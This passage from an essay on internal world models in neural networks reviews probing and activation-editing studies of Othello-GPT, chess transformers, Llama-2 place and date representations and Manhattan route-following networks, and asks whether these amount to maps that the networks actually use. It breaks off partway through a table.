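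The most plausible response combines the last two. On this view, the capacitor is a very poor map, with one quantity, one use and hardly any structure. Any strangeness in saying so comes mostly from the word "map". But meeting the four conditions then becomes a much smaller achievement, and we would also have to say how rich a network's internal structure is and how many ways the network can use it.

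### Looking for maps in the brain

Many philosophers who think that brains contain maps also think the maps are physical parts of the brain. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin argues that, if so, neuroscientists should be able to observe them, and he looks for them at several scales.

A single neuron in the visual part of the brain may fire most strongly when the animal sees a bar at a certain angle. For that response to be a map of the bar, parts of the response would have to correspond to parts of the bar. For example, the first electrical pulse might stand for the bar's left end. Facchin points out that neuroscientists don't claim anything like this.

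Whole brain regions look more promising as maps, but a neuron's effect on behaviour depends on its connections, not its location. In the region that receives touch signals, neighbouring patches of neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the body, so the region looks like a distorted drawing of a person. Yet rearranging these neurons without changing their connections would presumably leave the animal's behaviour unchanged, just as shuffling the thermostats did not change how the vents behaved.

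Facchin supports this with an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues (2016), who gave rats infrared sensors that sent signals to this region. In some rats but not others, the sensors' arrangement followed the layout of the body, so that a forward-facing sensor was connected to the part for the head. All the rats eventually learned to respond to the infrared light about equally well, although those with the matching arrangement learned faster. Their similar final performance suggests that they didn't need the match. It's weaker evidence that they didn't use it, because the difference in learning speed needs explaining and, as Facchin notes, changing the arrangement also changed which signals each neuron received.

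The rat's place cells avoid this objection, because what matters there is which cells activate which others. Facchin objects instead that the same cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events, so they don't correspond one-to-one to places. He finds the same problem in the brain region that controls movement. As young animals develop, more sites there come to control more than one limb, yet the animals' movements improve. If a one-to-one correspondence produced successful movement, we would expect the opposite.

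Defenders can reply that the standard definition requires a one-to-one mapping for only "at least some" of the objects. Facchin thinks the exceptions are too common for this reply to work. But the definition doesn't require the objects to be single cells. Even if each cell responds to many things, a pattern across a hundred cells might occur for only one place.

Some philosophers therefore look for the correspondence in the whole set of patterns that a brain region can produce. Researchers compare the similarities among these patterns with the similarities among things in the world, much as Abdou and colleagues did for colour terms. Facchin accepts that this comparison often reveals a correspondence but denies that it reveals a map. All the dots on a street map exist at once, whereas a brain region can produce only one of its patterns at a time. He argues that patterns that never exist together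 can't be parts of one structure, and that the table of similarities exists only in the researcher's computer.

If Facchin is right, this also undermines his earlier paper, because the successive lengths of a thermostat's strip don't exist at the same time either. He now says he is officially neutral about whether detectors are structural representations, but inclined to think they aren't. He also allows that each of the brain's responses might stand for something because of its place in the whole set, and that researchers may yet find genuine maps in the brain's spontaneous activity.

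### From brains to artificial networks

The argument about thermostats also applies to artificial networks, because it doesn't depend on what the detectors are made of. If a layer's activations vary with the temperatures or places mentioned in a text, some structural correspondence between them will almost certainly hold. The evidence about where neurons sit doesn't apply, because an engineer can reorder a layer's units, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. There is therefore no reason to expect the units' positions to form a map. The relevant relations are the distances and directions between activation vectors, which later layers can respond to.

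It also matters little if single units respond to many things. In the invented town, two of the three units had the same activation for the station as for the library, but the distances between the vectors still matched the distances in the town.

The objection about timing applies only in part. If a model reads about the station in one text and the harbour in another, the two vectors never exist together, and an experimenter who compares them has found only separate responses. But when a single prompt mentions both places, a transformer computes both vectors, and attention can combine information from them. The model's weights also exist all at once, but Facchin doubts that connections in a brain could form a map, since each one helps to store many facts, and the same doubt would apply to weights.

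Some of the criticism concerns the way researchers reason, and this applies to both fields. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin criticise researchers who posit a structure and then take a correlation with it as proof. A model that uses a map of a town will probably have matching distances among its vectors, but how much a match tells us depends on how likely it would be without a map:

new odds of a map = old odds × P(match | map) / P(match | no map)

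Suppose a match is 90% likely if the model uses a map and 60% likely if it doesn't. Finding a match then multiplies the odds that the model uses a map by only 1.5. The study of colour terms illustrates the problem, because simply counting neighbouring words produced some match with human colour perception. A better experiment would look for a result that is unlikely unless the model uses the map's relations.

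Artificial networks make such experiments much easier. Neuroscientists record only some of a brain's activity, and shuffling neurons without changing their connections is only a thought experiment. In an artificial network, researchers can record every activation and change any of them, but they have to choose the change carefully. If they swap the vectors for the station and the market, later layers will probably process each place as the other, and the wrong answers will show only that the individual vectors matter. It would be more informative to shift the station's vector slightly, so that the model still identifies the station but gives a different answer about its distance from the harbour.

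Even with complete access to a network, someone who thinks the capacitor is only a battery could watch such an experiment succeed and still say that the network contains a complicated causal mechanism and no representation. That dispute is about what counts as a representation. Whether a network contains any organised structure of this kind is a separate, factual question, and Facchin's survey of the brain can't answer it for a machine. On this question, sceptics have argued that a network that plays a board game learned many separate rules of thumb and has no internal board.

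## Board games: is the internal board used or only correlated?

Othello suits this dispute because the list of moves determines what is on every square, so an experimenter can compare the true board with whatever she finds inside a network. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

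In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random but legal moves. Each token names the square where a player has just placed a disc. The network was trained only to predict the next move, without being given the rules or the board. In games that were not in its training data, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues also chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a network without any of the games that began with it, and that network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

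The move list shows which squares are occupied but not the colours of the discs on them. A disc that black placed on move 5 may have changed colour several times by move 30, and the legal moves depend on its current colour. The network therefore has to compute the colours or some substitute for them.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They tried linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, and nonlinear probes, which are small networks in their own right. At the best layer for each probe, the error rates were:

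| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network has random weights, so it can't have learned a board. A probe can still identify about three-quarters of the squares correctly, because the network's activations carry information about the moves in scrambled form. An error rate of 25% is therefore no evidence of a learned board, but the drop to 1.7% after training needs an explanation.

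*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probe itself computed the board. The same kind of probe couldn't do this with the untrained network's activations, so this is less likely. But training might have left the moves in a form that is easier to convert into a board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this worry by changing the labels. They asked their probes whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. To see why this matters, let s be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then the disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is

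colour = s × t

A linear probe can add s and t but can't multiply them, so it couldn't read the colours even from a network that stored every s perfectly. With the new labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white. A probe this simple is unlikely to have computed the board itself. The new labels also suit the game, because the rules are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network.

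### Moving a disc

An accurate probe shows that the board can be decoded from the network's activations, but not whether the network uses it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares finding the internal board to discovering that a creature that has been calling out legal moves in your game has also arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid showing the game's exact state. It is reasonable to infer that the creature is keeping track of the board, but not that it bases its calls on the grid, since the seeds might be a record that plays no role in them. You could test this by moving a seed and checking whether the next call changes.

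Li and colleagues did the equivalent by running the network on part of a game and adjusting its activations in small steps until the probe's reading of one disc changed, for example from white to black. The move list stayed the same. They had to do this at several successive layers, because later layers also draw on unedited activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper on which some layers are still writing the board while others are already using it.

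They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If the edited board allowed N moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted one error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out. Suppose the legal moves are C3, D6 and F2, and the network's top three are C3, D6 and G7. That makes two errors, because G7 is illegal and F2 is missing.

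Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler edit. Since their linear probes gave them a direction in activation space for each possible state of each square, they could add that direction at every layer:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

Here α sets the size of the change. They could turn an opponent's disc into the player's own this way, or erase it. The average numbers of errors per position were:

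| Experiment | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The network's predictions fit the altered board poorly without the edit, but nearly all of them fit after it.

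### Boards that no game can reach

Half of Li and colleagues' 2,000 test cases used boards that no legal game could produce. For example, every game has four black discs and one white disc after the first move. Changing one black disc to white gives three black and two white, which can't happen in a legal game with five discs on the board.

If the network didn't use its internal board, editing that board would leave the predictions unchanged. A successful edit to a reachable board rules this out, but the edit might have moved the activations to where a different game would have put them, and the network might then have predicted the moves that usually follow games like that one. No game leads to an unreachable board, so the training data can't show which moves usually follow it. If an edit to an unreachable board succeeds, the later layers must have worked out the legal moves from the states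 of the squares.

However, the network may not have used the whole board to make these predictions. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines that run out from one square, and each of those lines may look ordinary even on an impossible board. The experiment is strong evidence that the network combines the states of several squares to predict a move, but weaker evidence that it has a general grasp of the game.

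### A pawn disappears from C2

Random Othello games are very different from what people write, and the linear edits had worked poorly on a network trained on human Othello games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the cause was too few human games. He trained two transformers on 16 million chess games from an online site, written in ordinary chess notation and processed one character at a time. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes on that network classified the contents of the board's squares with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

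Karvonen then found a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracted the direction for "my pawn on C2" from the activations. Without this edit, only 40.5% of the larger network's moves were legal on a board with the piece removed, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal.

That improvement alone could be misleading, since an edit that merely stopped the network from moving the pawn would produce much of it. The drop in moves that were legal on the original board, from 99.9% to 85.4%, is more informative. It occurred because the edited network sometimes moved other pieces onto occupied squares. For example, it might move a queen from D3 to C2, which is legal only if the pawn has gone. This suggests that removing the pawn changed the network's predictions for other pieces, as we would expect if it uses the squares together.

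Karvonen also found that the network estimates how good the players are. When he added a direction for high skill to the larger network's activations, its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. This estimate is closer to a gauge than to a map because it is a single quantity. Editing it still changed how well the network played, so a successful edit alone doesn't show that a network has a map.

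### Many small rules

In 2024, researchers who analysed Othello-GPT concluded that it probably computes the board with a large collection of local rules of thumb. One unit, for instance, becomes active if a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the internal board towards assigning B4, C4 and D4 to the opponent of the player about to move. The rule applies only to those squares, not to the same pattern elsewhere. It can be wrong because it ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, but later layers usually correct its errors.

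The researchers found similar specialisation in how the network predicts moves. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs along lines that make some move legal. For about three quarters of these, they found a unit in the fourth to sixth layers, counting from zero, that responds almost exactly when the board contains one of a small group of patterns that allow the same move. Switching off such units changed the predictions, usually only slightly.

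Later work describes these rules more systematically. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* defines rules by a square, a direction and the number of discs to flip in that direction. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, to identify the rules that individual neurons follow.

Many rough, local rules that correct each other's mistakes can still form an internal board. In Othello-GPT, the first group of rules sets the states of the squares, and the second group uses those states to predict moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* likewise describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves.

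The rules of thumb are a better objection to the idea that the network learned how Othello works. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says the network has a hidden model of both the board and the rules of the game, but the evidence is much better for the board than for the rules. Someone who knows the rule for trapping discs can apply it anywhere on the board, but a network with a separate version for square A4 would have to learn it again for A5.

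Othello-GPT may rely on rules that are only usually right because it has too few layers to update the board one move at a time. A person can follow a game by changing her picture of the board after every move. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer that did this would need as many layers as there are moves, up to 60. Othello-GPT has eight, so it has to work out many changes at once, and such rules could be a good way to do so.

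### What carries over to a new task

A network that predicts moves well may not have a coherent internal board, which is one reason *Chess-World-Model* (2026) proposes testing directly whether networks can recover the position. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests what a trained network carries over to new tasks.

They assign each Othello board a label of 0 or 1 at random and briefly train the network on 100 labelled move lists. Then they see what labels it gives to other move lists. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the same network each time. Because players can sometimes reach the same board by making moves in a different order, some of the move lists lead to the same board. A network that relies on the board should give these lists the same label. It should also often give different labels to lists that lead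 to different boards. Vafa and colleagues measure the two tendencies as

respecting the board = P(same label | same board)

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

and rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Training the transformer on Othello moves hardly changed its score for respecting the board, which went from 0.71 to 0.70, but lowered its score for distinguishing boards from 0.84 to 0.62. The other four types of network tested became better at respecting the board but worse at distinguishing boards. So after training, all five were more likely to treat different boards as the same.

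Vafa and colleagues found that the networks were more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. In another experiment, they trained a network to reconstruct the board. Even when it got some of the discs wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched those on the true one. They conclude that such networks recover only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

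This seems to conflict with probes that read 99.6% of squares correctly, but the two results are easier to reconcile than they look. If a probe's errors were independent, the chance of its getting all 64 squares right would be

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77

So a board that looks nearly perfect square by square could contain a mistake in almost a quarter of positions. Vafa and colleagues' test is stricter because it compares whole boards.

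The result might also depend on which layers represent the board. Training for a new task starts from a network whose last layers have learned to produce legal moves, and these layers may drop details of the board that aren't needed for that. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues' probe errors rose from 1.7% after the seventh layer to 4.6% after the eighth. The network could represent a fairly complete board in its middle layers, use it to find the legal moves, and pass on little else. That would explain both results, though neither experiment tests it.

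Even if this explanation is right, the internal board is less useful than an ordinary map. A street map used to find the station also shows which district has the most parks, but a network may struggle to use its board for anything except finding legal moves. Vafa and colleagues tested this with new tasks, such as deciding whether black or white has more discs. The scores for respecting and distinguishing boards matter in practice, because networks that scored better generally learned these tasks better.

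### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which according to Newton is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that would fit them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search found Newton's law when it used predictions from a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

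The transformer had evidently not learned one general law of gravity that it could apply to new tasks, but it might still have an accurate internal model of the orbits. Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their paths, before Newton explained those paths by a force. In the main simulation, a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so the network had little chance to learn about its mass from the positions. That can't fully explain the poor results, because they were just as poor when Vafa and colleagues simulated pairs of bodies with similar masses.

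They acknowledge that their method requires the experimenter to specify in advance which world model to look for. A low score is evidence that the network lacks that model, but the network may have another. The orbit experiment is therefore better evidence about whether the network learned Newton's laws than about whether networks have internal maps at all.

### Sixty-four detectors or a map?

The direction for "D4 is mine" works like a detector, which raises the question of whether the internal board is just 64 separate detectors, like the thermostats in the greenhouse. Each thermostat opened its own vent regardless of the others, but in Othello the state of one square never makes a move legal by itself. For example, a player can place a disc on G1 if there is an opponent's disc on F1 and one of her own on E1. If those two discs were swapped, the line would no longer allow the move, because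 the disc next to G1 would be her own.

The network therefore has to combine the states of squares that lie on the same line, and the units that respond to patterns seem to do this. This fits the standard definition of a structural correspondence, because each set of directions corresponds to a square, and feeding into the same pattern unit corresponds, at least roughly, to lying on the same line. Unlike the artificial relation R*, feeding into the same unit affects what the network does. If the units combined the wrong squares, the network would predict illegal moves.

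The internal board is still less map-like than the representation of the invented town, where distances between vectors matched distances between places. The network's connections seem to hold the relations between squares, while the activations represent what is currently on each square. Li and colleagues found that the vectors from their trained probes formed a rough grid, with neighbouring squares close together. But probes trained on a random network also gave a jumbled version of the grid, and a grid in the probes doesn't show that the network uses distances between squares.

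Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board and very similar features. The internal board is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network. These results are better evidence that the networks represent the board than that they use it, since several networks could learn the same board and make little use of it.

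The main evidence that the network uses its internal board still comes from experiments that edit that board. They show that later processing responds to the board, which is the causal sensitivity that Williams asks for. There is also good reason to think that the board's accuracy matters to success, because a network with an edited board makes moves that suit the false position and may be illegal in the real one.

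### A correct board and an illegal move

The most serious recent challenge to this conclusion comes from *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), which uses specially chosen move sequences to make networks predict illegal moves. The paper calculates the direction in which a small change to the activations would most affect the board probe's output, and does the same for the predicted next move. The two directions were almost at right angles, so the small changes that most affected the probe's reading of the board had almost no effect on the predicted move. The paper concludes that the causal link between the probe's reading and the predicted move is weak.

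However, it measured this in the activations that go straight into the final prediction step. No layers are left to use the board by then, so we should expect a weak link even if earlier layers relied on the board heavily. Li and colleagues ran into the same problem when they edited only the deepest layers. The probe's reading changed but the predictions didn't change to match, and they suggested that the network had too little computation left to respond.

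The study's other finding, which is harder to explain away, is that when the networks predicted an illegal move, the board that the probe read from the activations tended to match the true board better than the move did. The network might have used a correct board badly, as Yetman's driver does when she holds her map the wrong way round. Or it might have found the move by a shortcut that bypassed the board, which would not count as using a map.

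### What an edit can't show

Nanda and colleagues found direct evidence of such shortcuts in Othello-GPT. They compared the earliest layer at which the network had the whole board right with the earliest at which it had all the legal moves right. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves were often right at an earlier layer than the board. This also happened when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made each move legal. Late in a game most squares are full, and an empty one is likely to be a legal move, so a simpler method may often work.

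Yet editing the internal board in the second half of the game still worked, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The board can therefore guide the network's moves at a stage when the network often seems able to do without it. This doesn't establish how the network finds moves when nobody edits the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT has more than one way of finding legal moves, or that it makes an early guess and later refines it with the board.

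Interventions can also put a network into a state that it never enters by itself. Tests that use boards no game could reach do this deliberately, which is why they are such good tests. But they show what the later layers can do with an artificial state, which might differ from what they do in an ordinary game. Even an edit to a possible board can produce unusual activations. *MetaOthello* (2026), which repeats such edits in networks that learn more than one world model, warns that adding a direction at every layer may change too much. When Karvonen removed the pawn on C2, the probe's picture of the other pawns also became less distinct.

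A successful edit also doesn't show that the network would detect an error in its board. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, they changed the disc on C4 after one layer, and the next layer changed it back. This may be error correction, and Nanda and colleagues mention self-repair as one possible reason why edits to only a few layers tend to fail. They also suggest a simpler reason, which is that later layers still have access to information from before the edit. If each layer adds to the board using that information, it could restore the disc without checking the board for errors.

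In Li and colleagues' example, the restoration also stopped after they repeated the edit at several layers. The network then predicted moves for a board that contradicted the move list in its input.

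## Places and routes: does success depend on the map?

Othello-GPT's internal board falls short of an ordinary map partly because nobody has shown that the model uses distances between squares. Real places have distances and directions between them, and language models are trained on a lot of text about places. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 models.

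They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City, along with names and headlines that have dates. They ran each name through the model, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude, or the date. They scored the probes on names left out of training with

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

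so a perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one about 0. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the scores were:

| What the probe predicted | R² |
|---|---|
| Location, world | 0.911 |
| Location, United States | 0.864 |
| Location, New York City | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 |
| Publication date of headlines | 0.746 |

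A probe can score well at predicting locations around the world even if the model has no map. Suppose the model only stores which country each place is in. A probe could learn the latitude and longitude of each country's centre and put every French town in the middle of France. It would score well because most countries are small compared with the distances between them, but the countries' positions would be stored in the probe rather than the model.

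Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether a probe could locate places in a country that was left out of its training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing would give 50%. Leaving out the country raised the figure from 7% to 16%. For New York, leaving out a whole borough raised it from 26% to 43%, which is close to chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own layout, and they acknowledge that a hierarchy of broader groupings could produce the same result.

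Gurnee and Tegmark intervened only on individual units. In the 7-billion-weight model, they found a unit whose activation tracks release dates. When they fixed it at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. They also switched off individual units that track location or date. The words that then became hardest to predict were mostly climate types for one location unit, and most often "Europe" for another. The model evidently uses these units, but a unit that tracks dates measures a single quantity and isn't a map. They didn't test whether moving a city in the model's layout would change its answers about neighbouring cities.

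### Moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) changed where two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, represented cities. They trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Then they adjusted the activations at an earlier layer in small steps until a location probe became more accurate. The classifier became more accurate too. Steps in the opposite direction made it less accurate, and random changes had no effect. When they shifted Tokyo towards Buenos Aires in GPT-Neo, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its score for Japan fell, but not by enough to change its answer.

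The experimenters added that classifier themselves, so its answers don't show what the model itself uses. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-Neo complete sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of". Moving the cities' represented locations closer to their true coordinates raised the model's accuracy by only 0.0018, or about two more correct answers per thousand cities. Moving them farther away reduced its accuracy almost to zero.

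Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do, so better coordinates could hardly help. But eighty steps in the wrong direction may also have produced activations so unusual that the later layers couldn't process them. Random edits of the same size would help separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues used random edits with the classifier but don't report any for the sentences.

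Naming a country is also a poor test of a map, because a stored label, "Japan", would be enough. Questions about distance would be better. If an edit moved Tokyo to South America, and the model's answers then placed Tokyo closer to Lima than to Seoul but still described it normally in other respects, this would be good evidence that the model uses distances. The experimenter would still have to rule out that the edit had changed which place names the model predicts will appear together in text.

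### Cups, tables and mazes

A prompt can also describe a layout the model has never encountered. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, 2025) gave Llama-3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly. Tehenan and colleagues then asked whether the activations for these relations combine as directions in space do. If they do, "above" should be the opposite of "below", and adding "above" to "right" should give something like "diagonally above and to the right".

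They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The sums of simple relations matched the diagonal relations with an average similarity of only 0.40. When they kept only the few dimensions along which the relations varied most, the similarity rose to 0.99. The close match therefore exists only in a small part of the activations. With so few relations and dimensions, some agreement is also easy to get.

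Tehenan and colleagues also added the relation vectors to the model's activations, and report that the model uses these vectors to make its predictions. They count an edit as successful if the output contains the word for the added relation, but a vector that just makes the word "above" more likely would pass this test. Editing one relation and asking about another would be more convincing. Suppose a prompt puts both the cup and the lamp above the table but doesn't specify which is higher. If an edit moves the cup below the table, the model should also say that the cup is below the lamp.

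Mazes make it easier to test whether a network combines relations, because a path depends on many connections. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that receive a maze as a list of connections. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break each activation vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and found features that represented connections in the maze.

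Some of the networks failed when the list of connections was too long. But when the experimenters directly activated the features for extra connections, the same networks behaved as if the maze contained them. The failures on long lists therefore came from building the layout, not from using it. Testing only the networks' answers would have made the layout itself look faulty.

### Valid turns on impossible streets

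The best-known evidence against internal maps comes from a test that examined only the networks' answers. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. The routes joined the start and end points of real taxi rides on a street map with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from slightly varied versions of these, and some from random walks to the destination.

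All the networks seemed to have learned the streets. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The network trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time on start and destination pairs that weren't in its training data. Linear probes identified the taxi's current junction from the activations more than 90% of the time.

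Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect 4 to explain why legal moves are weak evidence of an internal map. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tried to draw the map that a network's routes imply. They sampled routes between 6,400 pairs of junctions from the network trained on random walks, and wrote a program that drew a new street only when no real street could explain a turn. The program also limited how long a street could be and how many could leave a junction. The resulting map still contained streets labeled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as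 the network's errors, the map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random slips in naming a turn. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

### Two tests on three junctions

Vafa and colleagues also defined two tests that don't require drawing anything. They are easiest to follow in the invented town from earlier. Suppose its straight road starts at the market in the west, passes the station and ends at the harbour in the east.

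A taxi can get from the market to the station by going east once, or by going east twice, to the harbour, and then west. From the station, it can go east or west, but it can't go east twice. A network that tracks the taxi's location should allow the same continuations after both routes. If it allows "west" after the short route but not after the long one, it fails the compression test, which requires the same continuations after every route to the same junction.

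The other test, distinction, measures whether the network tells different junctions apart. A taxi can go east from both the market and the station, so a network that confuses them may still predict a legal turn. But "east, east" is possible only from the market, so the network should accept that sequence there and reject it at the station. Both tests are necessary, because a network that treated every junction as the same place would pass the compression test perfectly.

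A network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every turn in that continuation a probability above 1%. Distinction has two scores, precision (the share of the differences the network finds that are real) and recall (the share of the real differences that it finds).

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
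| Varied shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks is nearly perfect at telling junctions apart but fails the compression test about half the time. The networks trained on efficient routes do badly on both.

### A forced turn

A driver who has memorised a route is lost if the police send her down a side street, while a driver with a map can find another way. Vafa and colleagues imposed such detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. They picked the replacement either at random or by taking the turn that the network ranked lowest, and always left the taxi a way to reach its destination. The share of valid routes fell as detours became more frequent:

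| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes, random detours | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, lowest-ranked turns | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, random detours | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks, lowest-ranked turns | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The fall at 1% is remarkable. The shortest training routes averaged about 38 turns, so if the test routes were similar, the chance of at least one detour was

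1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32

The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single forced turn was probably enough to invalidate most of the routes that had one. Without forced turns, this network almost always found the shortest route, so good performance on familiar kinds of route is very weak evidence of a coherent map. Forced detours are a much better test because remembered routes help little after a detour.

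Better training makes networks more robust to detours. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained new networks on the random walks for six passes through the data, instead of the one pass used in the original study. With random detours at 75% of turns, an ordinary network then produced valid routes 85% of the time. They trained a second network to also predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next turn, which rewards states that change in a regular way, as positions on a map do. This second network produced valid routes 95% of the time, and its compression score was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary network.

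*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several turns ahead on shortest routes improved its compression score but slightly lowered its score for distinction precision. The paper proposes a further change to the training that avoids this trade-off.

### A good map and the wrong place on it

Someone with a perfect map who thinks he is at the market when he is at the station will plan turns that don't exist, and an observer who drew a map from those turns would draw impossible streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the Manhattan results have the same explanation. Inside the large network trained on random walks, they found what they call a highly faithful map, but the network sometimes represents its position on that map incorrectly. In the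 terms used earlier, it makes position errors rather than map errors.

To find the map, the experimenters averaged the network's activations over many visits to each junction to get a characteristic vector for each. To test whether the network uses these vectors, they edited its activations when the taxi was one turn from its destination. They subtracted the vector for the taxi's real junction and added the vector for another junction that was also one turn from the destination, but in a different direction. If the network relies on these vectors to locate the taxi, it should choose the turn that would be correct from the other junction. It did so in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% with the vectors of random junctions.

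The network also seems to represent how the streets connect. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the vector for a junction and then input a turn, the vector for the correct next junction grew most for 77% of the streets they tested. A structural correspondence requires this sort of relation among internal states.

A linear probe could predict the latitude and longitude of unseen junctions from the vectors with an R² of 0.988, higher than any score in the Llama-2 study. But Beckmann and colleagues don't claim that the network uses these coordinates. The map it demonstrably uses is more like an underground map, which shows which stations connect but not how far apart they are. This map isn't enough for finding a destination, so the network also uses a "compass", two directions in its activations that encode which way the destination lies. When the experimenters removed the compass, more than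 99% of turns were still legal, but the network's success rate for distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%.

The network mistakes one junction for another because their vectors overlap. It represents more than 4,500 junctions in activation vectors with 1,600 units, and the junction vectors take up only a small part of that space. If the signal for the taxi's current junction weakens, the vector for another junction can become the most active, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only at that other junction. Many of these errors are harmless because junctions that allow the same turns tend to have similar vectors. The network can also often recover by using its record of recent positions.

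The signal is weakest on long routes that are still far from their destination. Such situations are very rare in the training data, but the routes used to reconstruct the map often led to them because their starts and destinations were typically 32 turns apart instead of 9. Situations with at least 60 turns made and 20 to go accounted for 5.4% of the test and 57% of the failures.

If position errors explain the failures, telling the network where it is should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the vector for the correct junction after every turn:

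| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
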